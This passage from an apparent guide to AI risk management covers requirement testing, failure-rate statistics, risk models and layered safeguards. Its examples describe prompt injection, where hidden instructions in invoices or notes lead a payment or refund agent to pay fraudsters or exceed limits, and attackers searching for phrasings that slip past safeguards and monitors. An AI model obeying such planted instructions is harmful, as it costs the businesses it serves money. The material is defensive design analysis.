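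They used this to derive eight rules for running such a tool, including logging every request to the model and recording the model's version. They added 21 rules for the analysis itself, such as making every safety constraint testable. In a trial with 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers, the 21 rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

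Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the tool, to see whether the eight rules would emerge from its design. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together produced text matching all eight, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini matched three. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models had the rules in their instructions, a keyword search counted the matches, and no safety engineers judged the results. But the models didn't simply copy the rules into every analysis, since the GPT pair matched none when it analysed ordinary hardware with the same instructions.

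The choice of model made a large difference to ordinary analyses as well. For an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system, the tool produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. The tool makes the model check every control action for all four types of unsafe control action, but the model also draws up the control structure, so it can still leave out whole control actions. Nobody checked how many entries were correct, so the longer list isn't necessarily better.

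The tool also handles failures in a questionable way. When another model's answers broke off in eight places, the tool entered "not applicable". The log records these failures, but someone reading only the finished table could conclude that those actions were safe.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using a model as a second source of ideas, after people have drawn the control structure and made their own list. People should stay responsible for the diagram because omitting one control action can remove 16 scenarios from the analysis. The model can suggest additions and look for missing links between hazards and losses, with an engineer checking each suggestion.

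The published results don't support letting a model assign risk classes or decide that an analysis is complete. Engineers should rate severity, exposure and controllability before they see a model's ratings. An ordinary program can then look up the risk class without error. Fraunhofer's tool suggests ratings before the engineer gives any, which could influence the engineer at the step where models did worst in SAFARI.

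A team that wants to rely on a newer model can test it on one of the team's own finished projects, preferably one that was never public. The team gives the model only the original design description and counts how many of the known hazards it finds, including any discovered after launch. Someone who doesn't know which entries came from the model should judge its other entries, since some may be real hazards that the original team missed.

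## How is a hazard turned into a test with a pass mark?

An entry such as "lack of robustness" tells a team what to worry about, but nobody can test for it directly. The team has to decide which disturbances matter, how to measure their effect, and how large an effect it will accept. In 2024, Schnitzer and colleagues published a method for making these decisions, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. It has four steps:

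1. The team selects the AI hazards that apply to its system. For example, problems with synthetic data matter only if the team uses synthetic data.
2. It breaks each hazard into goals that are specific enough to measure. Robustness in general is too broad, but robustness to fog is not.
3. It writes verifiable requirements for each goal. These are statements about the system or its development that evidence can show to be true or false.
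4. It measures the system against the requirements, treats whatever fails, and measures again until every requirement holds.

The fourth step is the loop from AI Hazard Management. In that process, the team goes straight from a hazard to a metric and an acceptance criterion. Setting goals in between makes gaps easier to see. For example, if a train has to run in winter and the robustness goals include fog but not snow, an outsider can notice the omission without knowing anything about the model.

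The team records the results in a table, with a row for each combination of hazard, life-cycle stage, goal, requirement and measure. An engineer who works only on the training data can filter the table for the rows on data collection. The finished table also supplies evidence for the system's safety case.

### A track detector for a driverless train

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrate the method on a driverless regional train from safe.trAIn, a German research project. One of the train's components finds the track in camera images. Its model labels each pixel 1 if it belongs to the track and 0 if it does not.

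The paper scores the detector by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the detector's answer and the correct answer, divided by the area covered by either. If the track covers 1,000 pixels and the detector marks 900, of which 800 are correct, the two areas together cover 1,100 pixels and the score is 800/1,100, or about 0.73. As with rare risk classes, plain accuracy would be a poor measure. If the track fills only a small part of the image, a detector that marks nothing still gets most pixels right, but its IoU is zero.

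The paper works through three AI hazards. In the table, x, ε and v are numbers the team has to choose, and each can differ from row to row.

| AI hazard | Goal | Verifiable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data labels | Labelling follows a sound process | Labellers keep to quality guidelines and pass a test on them |
| Incorrect data labels | The team knows how accurate the labels are and how much errors matter | A person has reviewed more than x% of the labels, and training on faulty labels changes the score by at most ε |
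| Incorrect data labels | A program finds suspicious labels | People correct or remove every image whose estimated label accuracy is below v |
| Problems of synthetic data | The detector does equally well on real and synthetic images | The two scores differ by at most ε |
| Problems of synthetic data | The detector processes both kinds of image in the same way | Its internal activity differs by at most ε |
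| Lack of robustness | Deliberate attacks are not relevant | Experts approve a written argument |
| Lack of robustness | The detector copes with known conditions | Its score in each condition is at least v |
| Lack of robustness | The detector has no unknown weaknesses | Its score on newly found difficult images is at least v |

**Label errors.** Models often learn well despite random labelling mistakes, but they can learn the wrong pattern from systematic ones. One labeller might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track, so the labelling guidelines have to define what counts as track.

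To find out how much label errors matter, the team trains the same model twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels with deliberate errors. It then tests both versions on a separate set of accurately labelled images. The requirement is

|PI(F_acc) − PI(F_inacc)| ≤ ε,

where PI is the performance indicator (here the average IoU), F_acc is the model trained on accurate labels, and F_inacc is the one trained on faulty labels. In words, the gap between the two scores must not exceed ε. The result applies to the detector on the train only if its developers trained it in the same way as the two test versions.

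A team can meet the requirement to review more than x% of the labels by reporting that it did the review, whatever the review found. It could check a tenth of the labels, find that half of those are wrong, correct them and pass, even though about half of the unchecked labels would probably be wrong too. A limit on the share of errors in the sample would prevent this.

**Synthetic data.** Real images of railway accidents are scarce, so developers create artificial ones. A detector might do well on these and badly on real images. The requirement is

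|PI(real) − PI(synthetic)| ≤ ε,

so the scores on the two kinds of image may differ by no more than ε. As with the noise test for the power-grid detector, a small gap doesn't show that either score is good. The two sets of images also have to match in other respects, such as weather. Otherwise, the comparison could mistake the effect of rain for the effect of simulation.

This result depends heavily on which images the team compares, so Schnitzer and colleagues add a test in which the team measures how strongly the units inside the model respond to real and synthetic images. If the two patterns of activity differ by more than a set amount, the synthetic data are suspect even if the scores match.

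The paper's treatment of robustness leaves out deliberate attacks because they are extremely unlikely, according to the project's risk analysis. The team still has to document this argument and have experts in safety, AI and railways approve it.

For natural disturbances, the team starts from the train's operational design domain. The relevant conditions are sensor noise, difficult lighting, bad weather, partly hidden objects, geometrical distortion of the image, and dust, droplets or defects on the lens. The team makes a test set for each condition, usually by altering real images, and the detector must reach the minimum score for every one:

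PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i,

where Dᵢ is the test set for a condition and vᵢ is its minimum score. The minimum can differ between conditions, depending on how likely and how dangerous each one is. A good score in rain can't make up for a bad one in fog, as it could if the team averaged them. But a detector could pass in fog and pass with dust on the lens, yet fail when both occur together, unless the team lists the combination as a condition of its own. With six types of condition, there are already 15 pairs.

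Nobody can be sure that the list of conditions is complete, so the last requirement is to search for new conditions that make the detector fail, then test the detector on the images the search produces.

### Choosing the numbers

The paper gives no numbers for x, ε or v. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, no single threshold suits every system, so experts in safety, AI and the field of use should choose the thresholds together. They leave how to do this largely to future research.

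Turning a hazard into a test with a pass mark is the hardest part of the method. Ideally, a team would start from the level of harm it can accept and work backwards to the score the detector needs. Suppose the train uses the detected track to decide whether an object is in its way, and the operator will accept at most one collision with an object per million journeys. An object lies on the track in one journey out of 1,000, and a second sensor catches 90% of the objects that the camera system misses. In a million journeys there will be 1,000 objects, and the camera system can miss ten of them because the second sensor will catch nine of the ten. The camera system's miss rate therefore has to be 1% or lower.

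All of these figures are invented, and a real team would struggle to find reliable ones. The limit is also sensitive to the assumptions. For example, if fog blinds both sensors at once, the second sensor may catch none of the objects that the camera system misses, and the limit falls to 0.1%.

The team would then have to convert the miss rate into an IoU, but no formula does this. An IoU of 0.9 could mean slightly ragged edges along the whole track, which may be harmless, or a missing stretch where an object is lying. The average can also hide complete failures. If the detector scores 0.96 on 990 images and zero on the other ten, its average is 0.95.

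Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for every metric could create false confidence, because it may be unclear how a component's score affects the safety of the whole train. They want the experts to discuss the results and record why the results are adequate. An engineer can easily give a true-or-false answer to whether 0.93 is greater than 0.90, but people can still dispute whether 0.90 is enough. The team therefore needs to record its reasons for choosing a threshold as well as the test result.

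### Requirements that no metric can settle

Some AI hazards have no score. For "poor model design choices", a procedural hazard, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest a requirement that developers justify their choices and that at least n independent experts review and approve the reasons. The more critical the application, the larger n should be.

For the track detector, the developers might have to explain why they chose a large model that takes half a second per image. A reviewer could ask how far the train travels in that time and whether a faster, slightly less accurate model would be safer. The evidence would be the written justification and the reviewers' approval.

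Anyone can check whether three experts signed, but not whether they were right. The paper also doesn't define "independent", so three colleagues with the same manager and deadline as the developers could qualify, and they might approve a choice that an outsider would reject.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for evaluating AI systems published that November, offers a scale that could help. It grades evidence by who produced it:

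- **I0:** the team that built or operates the system
- **I1:** a separate team in the same reporting line
- **I2:** a part of the organisation with its own reporting line
- **I3:** an outside party with no commercial dependence on the result

A requirement could then call for two reviewers at I2 or above. Srivastava notes that independence mainly removes one reason for reviewers to overlook a problem, and that it doesn't make evidence correct.

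### What a clean test proves

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a system can meet all of these requirements without anyone knowing how likely it is to cause harm. Statistics can sometimes provide part of the answer, an upper limit on how often the system fails.

If a system's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. When it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, or about 3/n for large n. After 300 trials with no failures, a team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but it can't claim that the rate is zero.

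| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Less than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Srivastava gives the first three counts, and the last follows from the same formula. A test that allows one failure needs more trials, about 47,400 to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If a team finds a failure and retrains the model, it can't simply add the new trials to the old ones, because it is now testing a different system.

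Testing alone cannot support some safety claims. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Supporting that claim with tests would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers can support claims like this only by combining tests with knowledge of how the parts work and fail, and that knowledge is much harder to obtain for a large model.

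Even a low failure rate can produce many failures in a heavily used system. If the system makes a million decisions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 failures a day.

The formula works only if the trials represent real use. Suppose the track detector fails on one image in 10,000 in summer and one in 100 in snow. A team could test it on 30,000 summer images, see no failures, and claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If a tenth of the train's operation is in snow, the true rate over the year is about 11 in 10,000. Testing on more summer images would not correct this error, though it would make the claim look stronger.

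Test cases that resemble each other provide fewer independent trials than their number suggests. A camera that records 25 images a second produces 30,000 in 20 minutes, but if the sun is low throughout, the images are closer to one trial than to 30,000. Even if they come from 100 separate journeys, the detector may tend to succeed or fail on a whole journey at a time. The number of independent trials is then closer to 100, which supports a claimed failure rate no lower than about 3%. Altering images to create test sets, as the robustness tests do, has the same problem, because 30 altered versions of each of 1,000 photographs still show only 1,000 scenes.

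Independence matters for safeguards too. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, both will fail together 2% of the time when their failures are unrelated. Srivastava points out that without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from zero to 10%. For example, two safeguards that run on the same server may both stop working when the server does.

### When most alarms are false

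A system can have excellent scores and still be of little use if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a fault detector finds 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings, and that one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault. In a million readings, this would happen:

| | Readings | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 100 | 99 |
| Normal readings | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

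Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. Operators may start to ignore the alarms, as in the sepsis example.

The test set can hide this problem. Developers often add extra examples of rare faults, because a realistic test set would contain too few to measure the detection rate. If half of the test readings come from faults, 99% of the alarms in the test will be real. The detection and false alarm rates are the same as before, and only the mixture of readings has changed. The team therefore has to recalculate the share of real alarms for the mixture it expects in use.

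A pass mark of "at most 1% false alarms" is much too lenient here. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one normal reading in 10,000. The developers could require two alarms in a row before the system alerts anyone. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 1% to 0.01%. But whatever disturbed the first reading may still be disturbing the second, so the improvement could be much smaller.

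### Harm without a failure

All the tests described so far check for failures. Srivastava's framework separates failure from harm, since a safeguard may stop a failure before it hurts anyone, and a system can cause harm while working as intended. It also evaluates the whole configured system (the model with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards) and has a separate equation for each of three ways harm can arise.

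**Harm from a failure** has an expected loss of

P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | F and H].

Here, F is a failure of the configured system, H is harm that results from it, and S is the severity of the harm. The expected loss for one use of the system, such as a single customer request, is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure gets past the safeguards and causes harm, times the average severity of that harm.

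Srivastava illustrates this with invented figures for an agent in three configurations:

| Configuration | Chance of failure | Chance of harm after a failure | Average severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independent safeguard | 4% | 80% | 60 | 1.92 |
| A separate program checks limits | 4% | 1% | 70 | 0.028 |
| The agent also has less authority | 3% | 0.5% | 60 | 0.009 |

The separate check cuts expected loss by more than 98% without making the model more reliable, so a test of the model alone would show no improvement. Average severity rises from 60 to 70 because the few harms that still get through are the larger ones.

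**Harm from correct behaviour** has no failure term:

expected loss = P(N) × E[S | N],

where N is harm from behaviour that meets every requirement. For example, a driverless train might correctly brake hard for a person on the track and injure a standing passenger. No test of the track detector would reveal this, so the team needs evidence about what happens to people when the system works.

**Harm from misuse** depends on what people try to do:

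expected loss = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt, controls) × E[S | success].

The chance that someone will try to misuse a system depends on the system and its safeguards, whereas the chance of a power line fault doesn't depend on the detector. If an agent gains access to bank accounts, more people have a reason to attack it. A stronger safeguard may deter some of them, while a trick that works may spread online and attract others. The result of a misuse test therefore applies only to the version tested and the effort the testers put in.

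Statistics from clean trials are also less reliable against attackers, who choose their cases instead of meeting them at random. Suppose one phrasing in 100 gets past an agent's safeguards. An attacker who tries 299 phrasings has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it.

Srivastava applies the framework to an invented customer-service agent that can pay refunds. In the first tests, instructions hidden in notes made the agent request a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 attempts. In a separate test, testers forced 25 such requests, and none led to a payment. That looks reassuring, but 25 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.7%, and the limit, set before the test, was 10%. Srivastava therefore marks the claim "unresolved", which does not count as safe. After the developers add an independent check and 60 forced requests produce no payment, the upper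 bound falls to 6.0% and the claim passes. (These figures use a slightly stricter bound than the table of clean trials. By that standard, a team would need 36 clean trials instead of 29 to support a 10% limit.)

The agent could also harm customers by correctly applying a bad refund policy. No data exist on this risk, so the record lists it as unknown rather than zero.

If the three losses overlap, adding them counts some harm twice. An average can also be small even when a disaster is possible, so Srivastava requires a separate look at severe scenarios. The first equation is a standard use of probability, but finding reliable numbers for it is harder. Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions, and Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for others to test.

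### Probabilistic risk assessment of general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can help people write emails, design drugs or attack computer networks, so there is no single task on which to measure its failures. Some researchers are trying to estimate its risks with probabilistic risk assessment, a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Analysts work out the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. They may work backwards from the disaster to its causes (a fault tree) or forwards from an initial event, such as a burst pipe, to its possible consequences (an event tree).

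*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, the first to use both kinds of tree on a large scale. The approach suits reactors because engineers can list the parts, know how they connect and often have records of how frequently they fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that a modern AI model does not divide neatly into parts with known failure rates. The paper compares analysing one to analysing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

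Wisakanto and colleagues therefore have assessors place the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands instead of giving precise probabilities. Many of the bands differ by a factor of ten. Assessors also write down their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but assessors can't use them to tell whether a safeguard has cut a risk by half.

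To quantify the risk, Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a cyberattack in steps, estimate the risk without AI, and then have experts judge how much a model with a given benchmark score would change each part of the estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The expected annual damage is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

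In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, so the damage averages $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the average triples to $30 million. The study gives each factor a range instead of a single value. A computer draws thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a range of possible damage.

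In the risk models, the best AI systems of the time increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. This evidence is tentative. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for only one scenario. Language models acting as experts supplied the rest, and one human expert checked for implausible values. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the language models estimated a lower total risk than the humans did, with less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates also depend on two benchmarks, and once AI systems can solve every task in them, the scores can't show whether the risk is still rising.

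Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues, who describe a workshop where 22 experts discussed what was holding the field back, consider this assumption rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI system has a 50% chance of managing each one. If the steps are independent, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success. But a system that can write malicious software can probably also help that software avoid detection. If the same underlying skill decides every step, the chance could be as high as 50%. Modelling these connections is laborious, since 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45.

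*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for this purpose. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Analysts can update them as new evidence arrives. According to Jackson and colleagues, the tables of probabilities can grow exponentially as the network gets more complex, and an ordinary network can't represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to an attack.

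The results are also hard to check. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that these risk models describe have not happened. Analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so their estimates of total risk may be too low.

A simpler approach is to ask experts for an overall probability. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. But the areas overlap, so the experts may have counted the same disaster more than once. The survey shows that many experts are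 worried, but as judgements, the estimates can't be used like measured failure rates.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that AI companies' safety frameworks typically set limits on capabilities rather than explicit numerical limits on risk. For example, a company may add safeguards if its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Such a limit can serve as a pass mark for a test, but it doesn't show how likely an attack is or how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

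The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, calls for risk estimates. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that a rating such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough, without a number, and warn that numbers can give a false sense of precision. The Code also requires a safety margin, because a test may miss some of what a model can do, and the model may become more capable afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave this margin out.

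Until these risk models can be checked against outcomes, they may be more useful for comparing safeguards than for setting a pass mark. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different figures for annual damage even when the same safeguard reduces it most in both.

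## How are risk treatments classified and chosen?

When a system fails a test, its developers usually have several ways to respond. Suppose a hidden instruction in an invoice tricks a company's accounts agent into paying a fraudster. The company could retrain the model, limit what the agent can do, have someone approve each payment, or stop using the agent. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists four broad responses to a risk, taken from NIST's framework: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. These differ in how much they help the people in danger. Insurance, for example, transfers the cost of an accident but doesn't make the accident less likely.

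Mitigation offers the most options. Developers and regulators sort these by priority, by the kind of hazard they treat, or by the type of action.

### Design, protection, information

Safety engineers traditionally prefer some treatments to others. For the fraudulent payment, the order of preference would look like this:

1. **Change the design.** The agent can choose a supplier but can't enter a bank account. Ordinary payment software takes the account from a register that the agent can't edit.
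2. **Add protective measures.** A separate program holds every payment above a limit until an employee approves it.
3. **Inform and train users.** The instructions warn about hidden text in invoices, and staff learn to recognise suspicious payments.

The register works even if nobody notices the hidden instruction. The warning works only if a busy employee remembers it at the right moment.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act lists its measures in the same order. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and, where appropriate, add controls for risks they can't eliminate. They must also give deployers (the organisations that use the system) information and, where appropriate, training. Providers must consider deployers' likely knowledge and experience, because a temporary clerk may not understand a warning that is clear to an accountant.

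Article 9 puts design first by reserving controls for risks "that cannot be eliminated", but it doesn't clearly rank controls above information. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from a German electrical engineering association, is therefore only partly right in stating that Article 9 sets no order of priority and that the European standard supplies one. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC has a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control", and VDE gives its three levels as inherently safe design, protective measures, and user information and training.

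This hierarchy suits machines better than it suits models. Removing a blade from a machine removes the hazard, but a model retrained to ignore hidden instructions will probably still follow some of them, even though retraining is also a design change. A payment limit enforced by ordinary software ranks lower because it is a protective measure, yet it may be much more dependable. In Srivastava's invented example, a separate check cut the expected loss by more than 98% without changing the model's reliability. A team can sensibly apply the hierarchy by first looking for a design that makes the harm impossible. If there isn't one, the team can compare retraining with protective measures by how much each reduces the risk.

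ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety equipment, separates measures that make the AI component itself more reliable, such as training for robustness, from measures that concern the system around it. In the surrounding system, engineers can add a supervisor that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits, a detector that triggers a switch to another component, or several different components that do the same job.

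### Matching treatments to hazards

Unlike the hierarchy, the hazard's mode helps a team decide which technique to use against mislabelled images or drifting data, because it shows whether the team needs a technical fix, a value judgement or a review of the developers' reasons.

Schnitzer and colleagues didn't pair their 24 hazards with treatments, and left that for later work. The following table does so for eight of the hazards, using common practice in machine learning:

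| AI hazard | Mode | Metric | Treatment | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data labels | Technical | Share of wrong labels in a random sample | Correct or remove suspicious examples | Removal can also discard rare, difficult cases |
| Insufficient data representation | Technical | Miss rate in each condition | Collect more examples of what is missing | There may be more personal data to protect |
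| Overfitting | Technical | Gap between training and validation scores | Regularisation | Too much of it causes underfitting |
| Lack of robustness | Technical | Drop in score on disturbed inputs | Train on disturbed examples | The score on ordinary inputs may fall |
| Uncertainty concerns | Technical | Gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | Send low-confidence cases to a person | Decisions take longer and cost more |
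| Data drift | Technical | Difference between recent inputs and training data | Retrain on recent data | The new model may fail where the old one succeeded |
| Discriminative data bias | Socio-technical | Difference in error rates between groups | Give under-represented groups more weight in training | Accuracy may fall for other groups |
| Inappropriate degree of automation | Procedural | No direct metric; once people approve decisions, the share of planted errors they catch | Require a person's approval | Decisions slow down, and people may approve by habit |

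The row on bias leaves out the hardest step, which is deciding what counts as fair. People have to make that decision, though a program can carry out whichever policy they choose. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women have one. If a recruitment tool recommends 80% of the licensed applicants in each group, it recommends 40 men and 24 women. Licensed men and women have the same chance of being recommended, but more men are recommended. To recommend 40 of each, the tool would have to include at least ten women without a licence. To recommend 24 of each, it would have to pass over more than half of the licensed men.

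### 831 proposals from 13 documents

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) sorted treatments by type of action. They looked for public documents from 2023 to 2025 that proposed a structured list of ways to reduce AI risk. They started with documents they already knew, followed the references, and looked for other work by prominent authors and organisations, rather than searching systematically. They screened the results informally and kept 13, including a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and a Californian bill.

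They extracted 831 mitigations, keeping the original wording where they could. Of these, 203 came from NIST's guidance on generative AI and 170 from a British government paper, so two documents supplied 45% of the collection. The researchers left out documents about particular sectors, and most of what they included concerns developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so less of it applies to the makers of a track detector.

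To build the categories, the researchers began with the mitigations from four documents. They tried grouping them by stage of risk management, by stage of the life cycle, by who acts, by the risk addressed, and by whether the action targets the technology or people's behaviour. A combination of life cycle and target accommodated the most entries. They then looked for mitigations that didn't fit, changed the categories, and tried the new version on another document. After three rounds, they had four categories with 23 subcategories:

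| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127), data governance (57), monitoring after launch (50) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125), board structure and oversight (35) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44), system documentation (37) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38), model and infrastructure security (32) |
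| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | None |

The unclassified entries include "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into a specific action.

The "testing and auditing" and "risk management" categories together account for 30% of the entries. Most of these actions help people find or understand a risk, but a failed test prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Only eight entries concern staged deployment, which limits harm directly. For example, a company that first uses its accounts agent with ten suppliers can lose money on only those ten. Saeri and colleagues caution that the number of entries doesn't show how important a treatment is or how many organisations use it. The number also depends on how finely each document divides its advice.

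The researchers had planned to rely heavily on language models for the extraction. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the models, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, missed some mitigations, merged others, and occasionally invented one. The researchers noticed this partway through and checked the whole database against the documents by hand. They still used models to suggest categories, but a person reviewed every suggestion.

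### What organisations do after an incident

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) compared the MIT categories with news reports of what happened after AI incidents. They had a language model extract the responses from 9,705 database entries, each represented by one article, and classified 6,893 of them. Many responses did not clearly fit the MIT taxonomy, so the researchers added four categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. They also added subcategories to the existing categories for investigating incidents and for training and support. These additions account for 37% to 42% of the labels, depending on the database.

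Denial is a response to an incident but not a treatment. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that it can prolong people's exposure to harm by delaying the information that courts and regulators need to act. The new subcategory for training and support fills a clearer gap, since training users is part of the third level of the hierarchy.

The results don't show how often companies use each treatment. Lawsuits and withdrawn products make the news, but a company may retrain a model or change its monitoring without telling anyone. Some of the reported measures had only been promised. The extraction was also imperfect, as a second language model checked 375 extracted statements against the articles and rated 86.7% of them as faithful.

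### When a treatment spoils another result

Robustness training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, as the fault detector for power grids showed. The damage can also appear in a test that seems unrelated. Suppose the detector must find at least 88% of faults in the original recordings, 84% in noisy ones and 84% in rural ones, and must raise the alarm within five seconds. The team tries three treatments, with these invented results:

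| Version | Original | Noisy | Rural | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 90% | 80% | 86% | 1 second |
| Retrained on noisy copies | 88% | 86% | 81% | 1 second |
| Retrained with regularisation | 86% | 84% | 84% | 1 second |
| Noise filter in front of the model | 89% | 85% | 85% | 3 seconds |

The filter is the only treatment that passes every test. A team that repeated only the tests on original and noisy recordings would instead choose the version trained on noisy copies, which scores best on noise. That version fails in the countryside, perhaps because the team made most of the noisy copies from city recordings. If the alarm had to sound within two seconds, no treatment would pass, and the team would have to combine treatments or reconsider how the detector is used.

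The side effects can extend to hazards that the team wasn't treating. *Amulet* (2025), which describes a software library for measuring such interactions, gives the example of adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it. This can make the model more vulnerable to privacy attacks and increase the risk of unfairness. The paper cites earlier work by Duddu and colleagues that identified overfitting and memorisation as key reasons. For instance, if a defence leads a model to memorise more of its training examples, an attacker may more easily work out whose data the developers used.

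After retraining a model, a team should repeat every test that depends on the model, including those for fairness and privacy. One advantage of treatments outside the model is that they leave the model unchanged. For example, a payment limit can't change how well the agent reads invoices, although it can delay legitimate payments.

The team should compare candidate treatments on the validation set. If it tries 20 versions on the test set and keeps the best, part of that version's lead will be luck.

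Under Article 9 of the AI Act, providers must use testing to identify the most suitable risk management measures, as well as to show that the finished system complies. They must also consider how the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness, interact.

### When two safeguards miss the same cases

Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of an agent's failures, so the first misses 100 out of 1,000. If the second safeguard's misses are independent of the first's, ten failures (1%) get past both. But if the second misses exactly the same cases, it adds no protection and all 100 (10%) get through.

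What matters is how well the second safeguard handles the cases that the first one missed, so its overall score can mislead. Suppose the company can choose between two additions:

| Second safeguard | Stops of all 1,000 failures | Stops of the 100 that the first missed | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the first | 900 | 20 | 80 |
| Different from the first | 600 | 60 | 40 |

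The different safeguard is much weaker by itself but leaves half as many failures. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this argument about AI safety research and recommends that researchers often prioritize techniques that fail in different circumstances from the existing ones, even if they fail more often. It also points out that even ten layers of protection are no better than one if their failures are perfectly correlated.

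Language models tend to fail on the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. The vote still helped, but a safety calculation that assumed independence would have greatly overstated the benefit.

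If the same model reads the invoice and checks the payment, one well-written hidden instruction may fool it twice. A program that checks the payment against the supplier register is probably safer, because it never reads the invoice's text and so is more likely to fail in different circumstances.

The effectiveness of safeguards also depends on how a company arranges them. Suppose a monitoring program flags suspicious payments while the agent runs, and an employee reviews only those payments. They stop a bad payment only if the monitor flags it and the employee rejects it. If the monitor flags 90% of bad payments and the employee rejects 90% of those, together they stop 81%, fewer than either would stop alone. They would stop 99% if the employee reviewed every payment, the monitor could block payments by itself, and their errors were independent.

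Reviewing every payment may be impractical. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 payments a day would take the employee more than eight hours. In the same time, the employee could spend ten minutes on each of 50 flagged payments and would probably make fewer mistakes. So the company has to compare a quick review of every payment with a careful review of those the monitor flags.

### How much do treatments reduce risk?

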